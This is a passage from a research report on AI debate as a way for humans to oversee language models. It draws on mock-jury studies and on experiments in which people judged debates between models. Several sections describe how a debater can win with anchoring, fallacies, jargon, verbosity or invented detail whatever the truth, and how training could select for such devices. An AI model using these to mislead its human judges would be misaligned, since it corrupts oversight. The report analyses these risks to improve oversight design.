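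The 54 participants were eligible for jury service and aged 22 to 75, and a third had served on a jury before. Each watched an hour-long video of a lawsuit in which a man claimed that polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The company he sued admitted that he had been exposed to PCBs at work, so the only question was whether they had caused his cancer. A biochemist testified for the plaintiff and an epidemiologist for the company.

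The four versions of the video differed only in the biochemist's language and credentials. In the simple versions, he said that PCBs had caused liver disease and liver cancer in rats and mice. In the complex versions, he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The simple and complex testimony were about equally long, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. The biochemist had either degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal, or degrees from obscure institutions, far fewer articles and a job at a large state university. The company's epidemiologist always had impressive credentials and used complex language.

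The jurors didn't discuss the case. Each gave a verdict, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 9, and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness. The researchers combined verdict and confidence into a score from −9 (certain that the company should win) to 9 (certain that the plaintiff should).

| Plaintiff's expert | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Verdict and confidence | Estimated probability that PCBs were the cause |
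|---|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony, strong credentials | 91% | 6.45 | 96% |
| Complex testimony, modest credentials | 64% | 1.28 | 49% |
| Simple testimony, strong credentials | 64% | 1.86 | 53% |
| Simple testimony, modest credentials | 83% | 4.17 | 70% |

When the testimony was complex, jurors found the expert more convincing if he had strong credentials. They also thought his arguments were stronger, although he made the same arguments either way. This fits the heuristic-systematic model's claim that a cue can change how people read an ambiguous message. When the testimony was simple, credentials made no significant difference.

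The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Each of the four groups had between 12 and 16 people, so the 91% means 11 jurors out of 12, and the 64% about 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this difference from Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. But the same test on these counts gives about 0.18, which is far from significant. If one more of the twelve jurors had voted for the company, the gap would have narrowed from 29 percentage points to 21.

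The interaction, meaning the difference between the effect of credentials when testimony is complex and when it is simple, is better supported. A standard test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, although Cooper and colleagues report a stronger result. But they didn't predict part of the interaction. When both experts spoke simply, the one with modest credentials did better than the prestigious one, and this reversal accounts for 19 of the 48 points by which the two effects differ. The jurors' probability estimates are the best evidence for the main claim, because the gap between 96% and 49% is very large and an estimate gives more information than a yes or no.

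The results also show how much a gap between the two sides' credentials can matter. The epidemiologist always had impressive credentials, so the biochemist was at best his equal when given strong credentials and was behind when given modest ones. The experiment therefore mostly measured the effect of having a weaker cue than the opponent, which corresponds to the cue gap in the earlier numerical illustration.

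At the end, the jurors answered ten true-or-false questions, mostly about the testimony. They averaged 7.27 correct answers, with no difference between the four groups. Complex language didn't measurably reduce what jurors remembered, even though people in a pilot test had rated it much harder to understand. As in the 1981 exam experiment, memory for the arguments seems to be a poor indicator of whether someone evaluated them.

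Nobody could mark these verdicts right or wrong, because the case was invented and the testimony had the same content in every version. The experiment shows that jurors gave weight to credentials, but not whether this made them less accurate. The two experts also never answered each other, and no lawyer cross-examined them, so the trial lacked the part of a debate that is supposed to protect the judge.

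### Highly paid witnesses and other cues

Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *Hired Gun Effect*, ran three mock-jury experiments on what can count against an expert. The first varied the expert's pay and credentials. The second gave all the experts strong credentials and varied their pay and how often they had testified. Jurors saw experts who were highly paid and testified often as hired guns, and neither liked nor believed them. The third compared simple and complex testimony. The hired-gun effect appeared again and was more likely when the testimony was complex.

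Jurors who distrust a highly paid witness may be reasoning sensibly, since Goldman counts an expert's interests among the evidence a novice can use. But a high fee is weak evidence against a witness, because leading scientists can also charge high fees, and jurors relied on it most when they were least able to check the testimony.

Some cues have no such justification. According to The Jury Expert, a periodical about jury research, Schuller and colleagues (2005) asked mock jurors to set damages in a price-fixing case and found that, when the expert's testimony was complex, jurors awarded more if the expert was a man.

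It isn't settled whether simple language helps an expert. The US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1995), which partly funded Cooper's work, quoted a member of the research team as saying that the most effective witness had strong credentials and used simple language. But in the results published the following year, the expert with strong credentials did worse when he spoke simply. Cooper and colleagues suggest that jurors expect an eminent scientist to sound like one and may react badly when he doesn't, but they call this speculation. *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence* (Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues, 2001), which reports an experiment with 120 mock jurors, found that verdicts favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clearly on their side and the experts used technical language. Jargon can therefore help the stronger case as well as the weaker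 one.

The largest of these experiments found little effect of credentials. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three studies with 1,853 mock jurors. An expert with either a PhD or only a bachelor's degree testified that DNA on a murder victim's car door matched that of the accused, a highway patrol officer. In the first two studies, jurors thought the expert with the PhD had more expertise, but the PhD multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.41 and 0.87 respectively, neither distinguishable from no effect. In the 1996 experiment, strong credentials multiplied the odds of a verdict for the plaintiff by about 6.6 when the testimony was complex.

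This result is consistent with the ELM. The jurors rated the explanation about 6 out of 7 for satisfaction, so they probably thought they understood it, and the ELM predicts that credentials matter less to people who can follow an argument. The jurors also heard no opposing expert. Still, the result suggests that credentials have no large, general effect on verdicts, and that the figures from the 1996 experiment are probably too high.

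Across the three studies, only satisfaction with the expert's explanation consistently predicted how expert he or she seemed and, through that, the verdict. In the first study, each extra point of satisfaction was associated with 88% higher odds of a verdict in line with the testimony. The causation could partly run the other way, because a juror who already thinks the officer is guilty may be more easily satisfied by evidence against him. The experiments with irrelevant neuroscience also showed that satisfaction is a poor guide to truth.

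### Sensitivity and scepticism

An opposing expert can make jurors better at telling good evidence from bad, or make them trust all of it less. Psychologists who study testimony about eyewitnesses call the first effect sensitivity and the second scepticism, and only sensitivity reliably makes verdicts more accurate.

Suppose an expert presents a study, which is either sound or flawed, and jurors decide whether to accept it. The table gives invented figures for jurors who hear no criticism of the study, jurors whom criticism makes more sceptical, and jurors whom it makes more sensitive to the study's quality.

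| Jurors | Accept a sound study | Accept a flawed study | Correct if half the studies are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| More sceptical | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| More sensitive | 75% | 35% | 70% |

The sceptical jurors reject more flawed studies but also more sound ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for sound and flawed studies remains 10 points, and they are right no more often than before when half the studies are sound. Scepticism would lower their accuracy from 64% to 52% if 80% of the studies were sound, and raise it from 46% to 58% if only 20% were. So a researcher who tests jurors only with flawed evidence would wrongly conclude that making them more sceptical had taught them to recognise flaws. An experiment has to include sound evidence too in order to distinguish better judgement from greater scepticism.

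*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports that in 10 of 12 studies before 1995, expert testimony about eyewitnesses made jurors more sceptical of them. Eight of these studies could show whether jurors had also become more sensitive, and only two found that they had.

Scepticism affects trials and AI debates differently. In a civil trial, the plaintiff has to prove the case, so jurors who doubt both experts equally will tend to find for the defendant. The judge of a debate usually has no default side. If an exchange of attacks lowers her trust in Alice and Bob equally, she still prefers whichever she preferred before, and her accuracy doesn't change. But if her doubts make the arguments influence her less, a difference in the debaters' confidence or the length of their arguments may decide the verdict more easily.

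### Whether jurors notice flawed research

In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that judges must check whether scientific evidence is reliable before jurors hear it. The Court expected that if judges let bad science through, cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof would limit the damage. Margaret Bull Kovera and her colleagues have spent much of the time since testing these safeguards. She reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

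Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave judges a description of a psychologist's study of sexually suggestive material and men's behaviour towards women at work. The study was sound in some versions, while in others it lacked a control group, contained a confound (something else that differed between the groups), or let the experimenter's expectations influence the results. The study's quality did not affect whether the judges would admit it.

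Lawyers did no better when Kovera, Russano and McAuliff (2002) gave them the same materials. Whatever the quality of the study, 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony. They seldom planned to cross-examine the expert about flaws in the study's design, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones. Jurors often missed the same flaws.

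A trial therefore relies on people without scientific training to find the flaws as well as to judge them. In a debate between two copies of one model, the opponent knows as much as the debater. If Alice knows enough to hide that her evidence lacks a control group, Bob should be able to notice it. This is probably the greatest advantage of AI debate over a trial, but the judge still has to see why the flaw matters.

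### Cross-examination and opposing experts

When a well-informed lawyer pointed out during cross-examination that a study had no control group, jurors recognised the problem. But cross-examination didn't help them recognise that a study failed to measure what it claimed to measure, or that a psychological test gave unreliable results. One possible reason is that some people already know what a control group is for. Hans cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify its value. A short criticism can remind these people of what they know, but to understand a criticism of a test's reliability, they would first have to learn how psychologists judge it.

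Opposing experts had more mixed effects. Levett and Kovera (2008) gave people from the community a case summary with an expert whose evidence was of high or low quality, and some of them also heard from an opposing expert. According to Hans, those who heard the opposing expert were more sceptical of expert testimony even when the first expert's evidence was good, and were no better at telling good evidence from bad, though they did notice some difference in quality. In a later experiment by Jones and Kovera (2015), the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws in the first expert's study and explain how they undermined its conclusions, and the jurors became more sensitive to the study's quality. This one demonstration could have had that effect for many reasons, but it resembles the honest debater's task of connecting a flaw to the conclusion in steps that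 the judge can follow.

Hans also describes newer experiments on forensic evidence in which defence experts seemed to do well. Mitchell and Garrett (2021) found that a defence expert could cancel the effect of the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to compare, or that it excluded the defendant. General testimony about method and error rates had less effect. In another study, an expert who described research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the influence of the prosecution's firearms examiner. These results show that an opposing expert can persuade jurors. Testing whether he also makes them more accurate would require varying whether the prosecution's evidence deserved to be believed, because a false claim that a print excluded the defendant might have persuaded jurors just as well.

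### A mock trial with a better answer

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) adapted Cooper's PCB case so that one expert had better evidence than the other. The strong expert's rat study had a control group, gave the PCBs in a realistic way, and had passed peer review. The weak expert's study lacked all of these. The experts had similar credentials and pay, and the researchers varied whether the plaintiff or the company had the strong study. They counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the strong expert. This standard is closer to truth than a pretest of which arguments people like, although a well-designed study can still reach a wrong conclusion in a real case.

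The participants were 192 students in 32 juries of six. All heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they had testified. Half also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weak expert's study. The jurors gave individual verdicts, deliberated for up to half an hour, and then gave individual verdicts again. They also rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

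| Questioning of the weak expert | Rating | Strong expert | Weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, pay and frequency only | Before deliberation | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| | After deliberation | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Flaws in the study as well | Before deliberation | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| | After deliberation | 5.07 | 3.52 |

After deliberation, jurors who had heard about the flaws were more sensitive to the experts' quality than jurors who hadn't, trusting the strong expert more and the weak one less. Before deliberation, they had rated the two experts almost equally, so hearing the criticism wasn't enough, and they seem to have needed to discuss it.

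The effect on verdicts is harder to assess. The researchers combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a 22-point scale. Jurors who heard about the flaws averaged only about one point higher, but the estimated difference was 4.2 points in their statistical model, which includes interactions with deliberation and thinking style. Jurors in both conditions already leaned towards the accurate verdict before they deliberated, even those who rated the weak expert as slightly more credible, so the verdicts and credibility ratings don't fully agree.

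Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict within half an hour. A jury was more likely to reach it when the jurors who favoured it spent more of their comments on the experts' credentials and pay. The successful juries did not simply talk more about the science. Salerno and colleagues think these comments persuaded jurors whom the science had not. The finding is tentative because there were only 32 juries, but it fits the idea that a peripheral cue can help whichever side uses it, including the side that is right.

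In Salerno's experiment, the lawyer attacked the method of the weak study but never that of the strong one, so jurors could do well by trusting any criticism they heard. But in a debate, the dishonest debater will criticise sound evidence too, and telling a valid criticism from an invalid one may be as hard for the judge as judging the original study.

*The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* found that people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research as stronger and more credible than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts didn't consistently reflect these ratings. This matters for debate training because the verdict is usually the only feedback debaters get. Designers could also ask judges to rate each argument, and check whether the ratings identify the honest debater more often than the verdicts do.

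### What real jurors do

Interviews and court records give a more favourable picture of jurors than the mock trials do. Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials. These jurors described weighing both the expert and what the expert said, although critics often say that jurors judge experts mainly by their personal characteristics.

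We can't take such accounts at face value. A juror may sincerely remember weighing the evidence even though the expert's manner decided the matter, as the research on biased reading would predict. But Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues found a similar pattern in what jurors did during trials. In fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may submit written questions to witnesses, jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only about 15 of them (5.8%) concerned credentials or experience, while a third concerned causation. In the recorded deliberations, jurors with a better understanding of the evidence explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence.

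Jurors' questions show what they wanted to know, but not what decided the verdict. A juror can ask how a chemical causes cancer, fail to follow the answer, and then believe the expert who answered more smoothly. Still, the questions are good evidence that real jurors try to follow the arguments, so any reliance on cues probably comes more from limited ability than from lack of effort.

Researchers have also compared juries' verdicts with those the presiding judges say they would have reached. In one classic study, judge and jury agreed in 78% of civil trials. Several studies found that agreement was about as common in complex trials as in simple ones. This suggests that complex evidence doesn't mislead juries, but only if the judges understood it. Hans cites a study in which only 7.35% of US federal judges had majored in science or technology, so judge and jury might agree because both relied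 on the same cues. A verdict can also depend on many things besides the technical dispute.

Richard Lempert examined thirteen complex jury trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, and rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. He blamed the weaker verdicts partly on how lawyers and judges had run the trials. In one case, an expert for several plaintiffs testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time, but didn't mention that it progresses differently in different people. The company being sued didn't call a witness to explain this, so the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one.

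### Aids for jurors

Courts have tried to make technical evidence easier for jurors to use. Hans and her colleagues tested several aids using a video of a trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA, which can help identify the source of a hair. The table includes their results and those of a small study of a video that teaches jurors about patents.

| Aid | Result |
|---|---|
| Taking notes | No gain in this one-hour trial, though other studies often find one |
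| Putting questions to the experts | No gain in this trial, though other studies often find one |
| A notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary | Better performance |
| A checklist to guide the decision | Better performance |
| Deliberation | Better understanding, most of all among jurors with less formal education |
| A tutorial video about patents | A large gain in knowledge |

A short text debate probably resembles the one-hour trial, since the judge can reread the transcript, so notes may add little. A glossary and a checklist should help more, and both are easy to provide. They might raise the share of debates that a judge can follow (e in the earlier formula), but these tests didn't measure whether jurors who used them also relied less on credentials or demeanour.

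Whoever writes such aids can influence the verdict. Some patent lawyers objected to the tutorial video because they thought it favoured the patent office's point of view. If a debater wrote the glossary, it could define a disputed term in its own favour. Designers could let both debaters propose definitions and show the judge only those both accept, but the debaters may disagree on exactly the terms she needs.

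How experts express numbers also affects jurors. According to Hans, people are more impressed by a 0.001 probability that a random person's DNA would match than by a 1 in 1,000 chance, although the two are equal. People who are poor with numbers are also less likely to see that 10% and 10 out of 100 are the same. A debater could learn to choose whichever form favours its side, but a program can easily prevent this by showing every probability in both forms.

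Courts could instead seat special juries of more educated jurors, as some people have proposed for complex cases. Educated jurors understand scientific evidence better, but they can also be more skilled at defending what they already believe. In one study, people with greater scientific literacy were more biased when evaluating information about climate change. A better-educated judge is likely to do better in a debate about an obscure lemma, but in a debate about a political controversy, the gain in understanding might not make up for the bias.

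A neutral expert may not solve the problem either. According to NSF, Cooper's research found that a court-appointed expert didn't automatically influence jurors more than the experts the two sides called. Jurors who can't evaluate an argument must still decide how far to trust the person making it, even when that person is neutral.

### How a trial differs from an AI debate

Jurors can see and hear the experts, whereas the judge of a text debate sees only what they wrote. She can't respond to a witness's face, voice or gender, and Schuller's result suggests that this is an improvement. But she also misses any hesitation that might reveal how much a witness knows. Cooper and colleagues wondered whether jurors who didn't know an expert's credentials would use his posture, smiles or clothing instead, and noted that these are harder to connect with whether he is right. The judge of a text debate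 would probably use tone and length.

Jurors usually know something about each expert's education, employer and fee, which differ between the two sides. In a debate between two copies of one model, there are no such differences, so the results on credentials and hired guns apply to AI debate only indirectly. They suggest that a judge who can't follow the testimony will rely on something else, but they don't show how strongly she will respond to other cues, such as confident prose.

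Juries also deliberate, whereas a single judge has nobody to explain a point she missed. Salerno's jurors told the strong expert from the weak one only after talking to each other, and in the Arizona trials the jurors who understood the evidence helped the others. Designers can ask several people to judge the same debate and count their votes, but if the judges never talk, voting only averages their errors. It won't correct a preference they all share, such as one for the more confident debater.

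Expert witnesses also differ from AI debaters in how they learn to persuade. Each side in a lawsuit picks experts who will support it, and Brewer warned that the market for expert witnesses rewards a convincing demeanour. But most experts learned their subject for other reasons, and they testify too seldom to discover by trial and error exactly what jurors respond to. Debate training would adjust a model after every verdict, over far more cases than any witness sees. The model could then find and use every time a preference that shifts a mock jury's verdicts by a few points, which a human witness might never notice.

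## People judging AI debates

Several research groups have had people judge AI debates on questions with known answers. Unlike the attitude experiments and most of the mock trials, these studies can show how often judges reach the right answer.

### Rhetorical devices in detective stories

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether surface features sway the judge, using four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Each side gave an opening that set out facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The models were told not to invent facts, and the judges hadn't read the story.

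The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to include one of four devices:

- **Anchoring** exploits people's tendency to stay close to the first information they receive. The researchers changed where earlier information reappeared in the argument.
- **Fallacies** included straw men, false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- **Jargon** meant technical or legal wording that added no information.
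- **Verbosity** meant longer speeches with one more supporting reason.

Each story had one plain debate and sixteen altered ones, in which each device appeared on each side in two versions, making 68 debates in all. Each device appeared on the true side in half of its debates and on the false side in the other half, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. They had to spend a minimum amount of time on each speech, and the researchers excluded people who read implausibly fast or failed a check on the story, so inattention probably explains little of the result.

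The 8.6-point shift towards the side that used the devices, mentioned earlier, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. If a side would otherwise win half of its debates, using a device would raise its share to nearly 59%, and facing one would lower its share to about 41%. The estimates for the individual devices are much less certain:

| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
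|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four reached statistical significance, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

Not all the devices depend on the peripheral route. Jargon and verbosity are cues in the ELM's sense, but a judge who accepts a false dilemma may have read the argument closely and reasoned badly, which is a mistake on the central route. The pooled figure therefore measures how much judges respond to anything other than the truth, not only to cues.

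*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases its safety argument on judges' systematic errors being small, but leaves open how small they must be. The shift Liu and colleagues found is a systematic error because a debater can gain from it every time, whichever answer the debater defends.

### What the detective debates leave open

The experiment is less informative about whether an opponent protects the judge. For the altered debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side with the device and kept the opponent's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy, translated the jargon or answered the extra reason in a padded speech. An opponent who could react might have reduced the shift. The opponent might also have copied the device, but no debate in the experiment gave it to both sides.

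The researchers also screened the altered debates on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away, and rewrote those that failed. Ordinary jargon or padding might therefore have less effect on people than these devices. But training a debater to win would select much more strongly for devices that work, so its devices might have more effect.

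After the verdict, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Of those who read an altered debate, 30% correctly named the side with the device, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the device may have led judges to discount it, or judges who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. Only 11% identified the type of device, so judges seem unlikely to spot such devices reliably without help.

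Overall, the judges were right about 52% of the time, little better than chance. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as an advantage for the first speaker. However, the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke second may have been harder. The study also cannot show how well people judge debates in general, because it used only four stories, each with an innocent suspect whom many readers had suspected.

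Finally, the experiment didn't compare experts with novices. A detective story requires no special knowledge, and the judges were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't read it. The ELM predicts that cues would sway a judge more in a debate about an obscure lemma, but nobody has tested this by showing the same altered debates to algebraists and laypeople.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

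Besides mirror life, Carro and colleagues chose subjects such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

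The judges' rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate is statistically significant, but the gain is large partly because they happened to start below the 50% expected from coin tosses. Tossing a coin after the debate would have produced more than half of the improvement. The group with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, ending about 9 points below the debate group. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, and a 9-point gap between groups of that size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25).

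Another 127 people read a debate alone before discussing it in groups, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion. This gain wasn't significant by itself after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But across both sets of judges, about 61% were right after reading a debate, which is clearly better than chance. So debate probably helped these judges, although about four in ten still chose the false statement.

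It is hard to say what the judges relied on. The debaters had no way to prove a fact to the judge, so she had to decide which of two unfamiliar accounts sounded right. In all ten topics, the true general position was that scientists had achieved something or were making progress, and the false one was that they hadn't. The honest debater could therefore usually name a mission, a laboratory or a date, while the other had to deny that the thing existed. A judge who trusted the side with more concrete detail might have done well here without learning anything about fusion. On other subjects, the same rule could help a debater who invents the details.

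Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that their debate hadn't covered. After a debate about the 1970s policy, for instance, the question might be about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for the debated claim. Judges who remembered only that one debater had sounded better would have had some difficulty answering, unless they also remembered that debater's general position. But with 89 people, the result doesn't differ significantly from chance.

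### Contested claims about COVID-19

Some judges have firm opinions about the question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, citing reference material the researchers supplied, and the judge could question either debater. In other sessions, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

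| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges, so prior scepticism didn't stop people from learning from it. Its advantage over a single adviser was clear only for mainstream judges. Among sceptics, the difference of 4.7 points could be due to chance.

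In sessions with a single, unopposed adviser, about half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when the adviser was wrong. Three quarters of those who started with the wrong answer changed their minds when the adviser was right. The truth was more persuasive, but not by enough to make an unreliable adviser useful. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and in 8.6% of debates.

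An opponent in a debate can help a lot by stopping the judge from giving up a correct belief. This is true even if she understands the subject no better afterwards, because two conflicting arguments may leave her view unchanged. That is safer than her being misled, but it gives a training process little new information about the truth.

Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge states and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, so with the adviser they would have done better by always saying 50%. They were overconfident in both cases, but less so after a debate.

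### Quotes that the judge can check

The strongest results for debate come from a setting in which the debaters could prove some of their claims. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not, an arrangement researchers call information asymmetry. Each debater had three turns of at most 150 words. A program checked each quote from the story and marked it as verified only if it matched the text exactly. The judges were told to trust only verified quotes.

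People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. In earlier tests of the same kind of question, people who had the full story scored 89%. Khan and colleagues chose especially clear questions, so people with the full story would probably score a little higher on their set.

Suppose two debaters disagree about why a captain in a story abandoned his ship. Alice says that he panicked. Bob says that he had orders to leave, and quotes the line in which he receives them. The judge knows nothing else about the story, but the quote is verified, so she knows that the line is in it, and she knows what an order is. She can therefore assess Bob's claim by reading the line. In the ELM's terms, the quote has raised her ability to weigh the argument. It has also raised e, the share of debates she can follow,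 in the formula from the start of this report.

The check covers only the words, so the line could come from a dream or from a character who is lying, and Alice has to quote the surrounding passage to show this. A verification mark can also act as a cue if a judge just counts how many each side has. But a debater who wants more marks has to find real passages, and the true side usually has better ones to choose from, so marks are probably more informative than a confident tone.

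Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The judges also lacked only the text and could have understood it if they had read it, whereas a judge who doesn't know what a functor is gains little from a verified quote from an algebra textbook.

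Khan and colleagues used unusually good judges. They trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how much they agreed with each other and how well they explained their answers. The most common reason the judges chose the wrong answer after a debate was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by quoting the wrong passages. Asking the debaters questions during the debate did not change the judges' accuracy.

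An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also hid the story from the judges but used human debaters. A central reason for wrong verdicts was that judges ended the debate too early, sometimes right after changing their minds. The paper suggests making judges wait for another round or paying them more for being right. These remedies address motivation, so even when judges lack information, some of their errors may come from too little effort.

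The table compares the four experiments in which language models debated before human judges.

| Experiment | What debaters could show the judge | Accuracy before or without help | After a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Quotes that a program had checked | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations of sources | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Their own statements | 41% | 49% | 58% |
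| Liu and colleagues | Their own statements about the story | not measured | not tested | about 52% |

Judges were most accurate in the experiments where they could check the most. The experiments differed in their subjects, debaters and judges, so this only suggests that checking helped. An experiment that gave some judges quotes marked as verified and others the same quotes without the marks would show how much the checking contributes to accuracy.

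### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

In the earlier examples, debaters who became more persuasive by sounding surer or writing more made the judge less reliable, but Khan and colleagues found that persuasive debaters can also make verdicts more accurate. They had debaters write up to sixteen versions of each argument, and another model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the one it thought most persuasive. They then held tournaments between debaters of different strengths. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it defended the true answer. So when two copies of the same model debated, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts.

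Selection for persuasiveness made judges' verdicts more accurate when advisers faced an opponent. With a single adviser, it made verdicts less accurate because it helped advisers with wrong answers more than those with right ones.

But the judges in these comparisons were language models. The human judges saw only debates between highly persuasive debaters, so the experiment doesn't show that their accuracy rose with persuasiveness. Picking the best of sixteen arguments is also mild pressure compared with training a debater by reinforcement learning, which can produce habits that no model would show in sixteen attempts.

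### Deferring to the AI

When copies of one model debate each other, a judge can't pick a side based on who is speaking. But if she knows which answer the model itself favours, she may just accept it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies how people behave when they know the AI's answer.

In one study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that it was usually but not always right. They then did about 20 minutes of online research and gave a final probability. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

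Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. The extra research questions didn't improve accuracy. Participants were right about 73% of the time with them and 74% without them, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had simply accepted every GPT-4 answer.

Many participants said their confidence rose because they found nothing against the model's answer. One wrote that "more often than not, AI is correct". Finding no contradiction is weak evidence for an answer when the person checking might not recognise one. Suppose that a layperson finds nothing against 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, finding nothing should raise her confidence in an answer from 75% to only 77%.

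A debate is meant to help a judge who can't spot a contradiction herself, since an opponent who knows the subject can find it for her. Recchia and colleagues tested only a very short debate, in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and a weaker model. Participants who talked to the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also read one argument for each answer and 75% for the model alone. The researchers say that longer debates might do better.

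Deference may also explain some earlier successes. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model did better on difficult questions than people without the model or the model alone. This suggested that people could supervise the model by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the factual questions, the less people had talked to the model, the more often they were right, and they were right most often when they hadn't talked to it at all. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

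Answering what you know and copying the model on everything else can beat both partners without any real supervision. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she is right 65% of the time. The model is right 70% of the time. With this strategy, she is right on 30% + 70% × 70%, or 79%. But she hasn't caught any mistakes on questions she couldn't already answer, and she wouldn't notice if the model started lying on them. The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants did this, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more errors. The researchers found no such pattern on the questions about stories.

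Comparing debate with a single adviser is complicated because the judge can simply defer to the adviser. In the experiments by Khan, Rahman and Carro, the adviser defended a wrong answer about half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right about half of the time. Real users ask models for the answers that the models think best. Recchia and colleagues know of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any such supervision method than with a leading model that chose its own answer. Trusting an honest model that knows more than the judge may well be more accurate than judging a debate. Debate is meant for judges who don't know whether they can trust the model, so comparisons with both kinds of adviser are useful, and a designer needs to know how much accuracy is lost by using debate when the model is honest.

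### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better together. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, as List and Pettit (2003) state it in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, a larger group that decides by majority is more likely to be right if each member has a better than even chance of being right and the members judge independently.

Suppose five independent judges are each right 61% of the time, like the novice in the earlier illustration when the debaters were equally confident. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

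10 × 0.61³ × 0.39² + 5 × 0.61⁴ × 0.39 + 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.70

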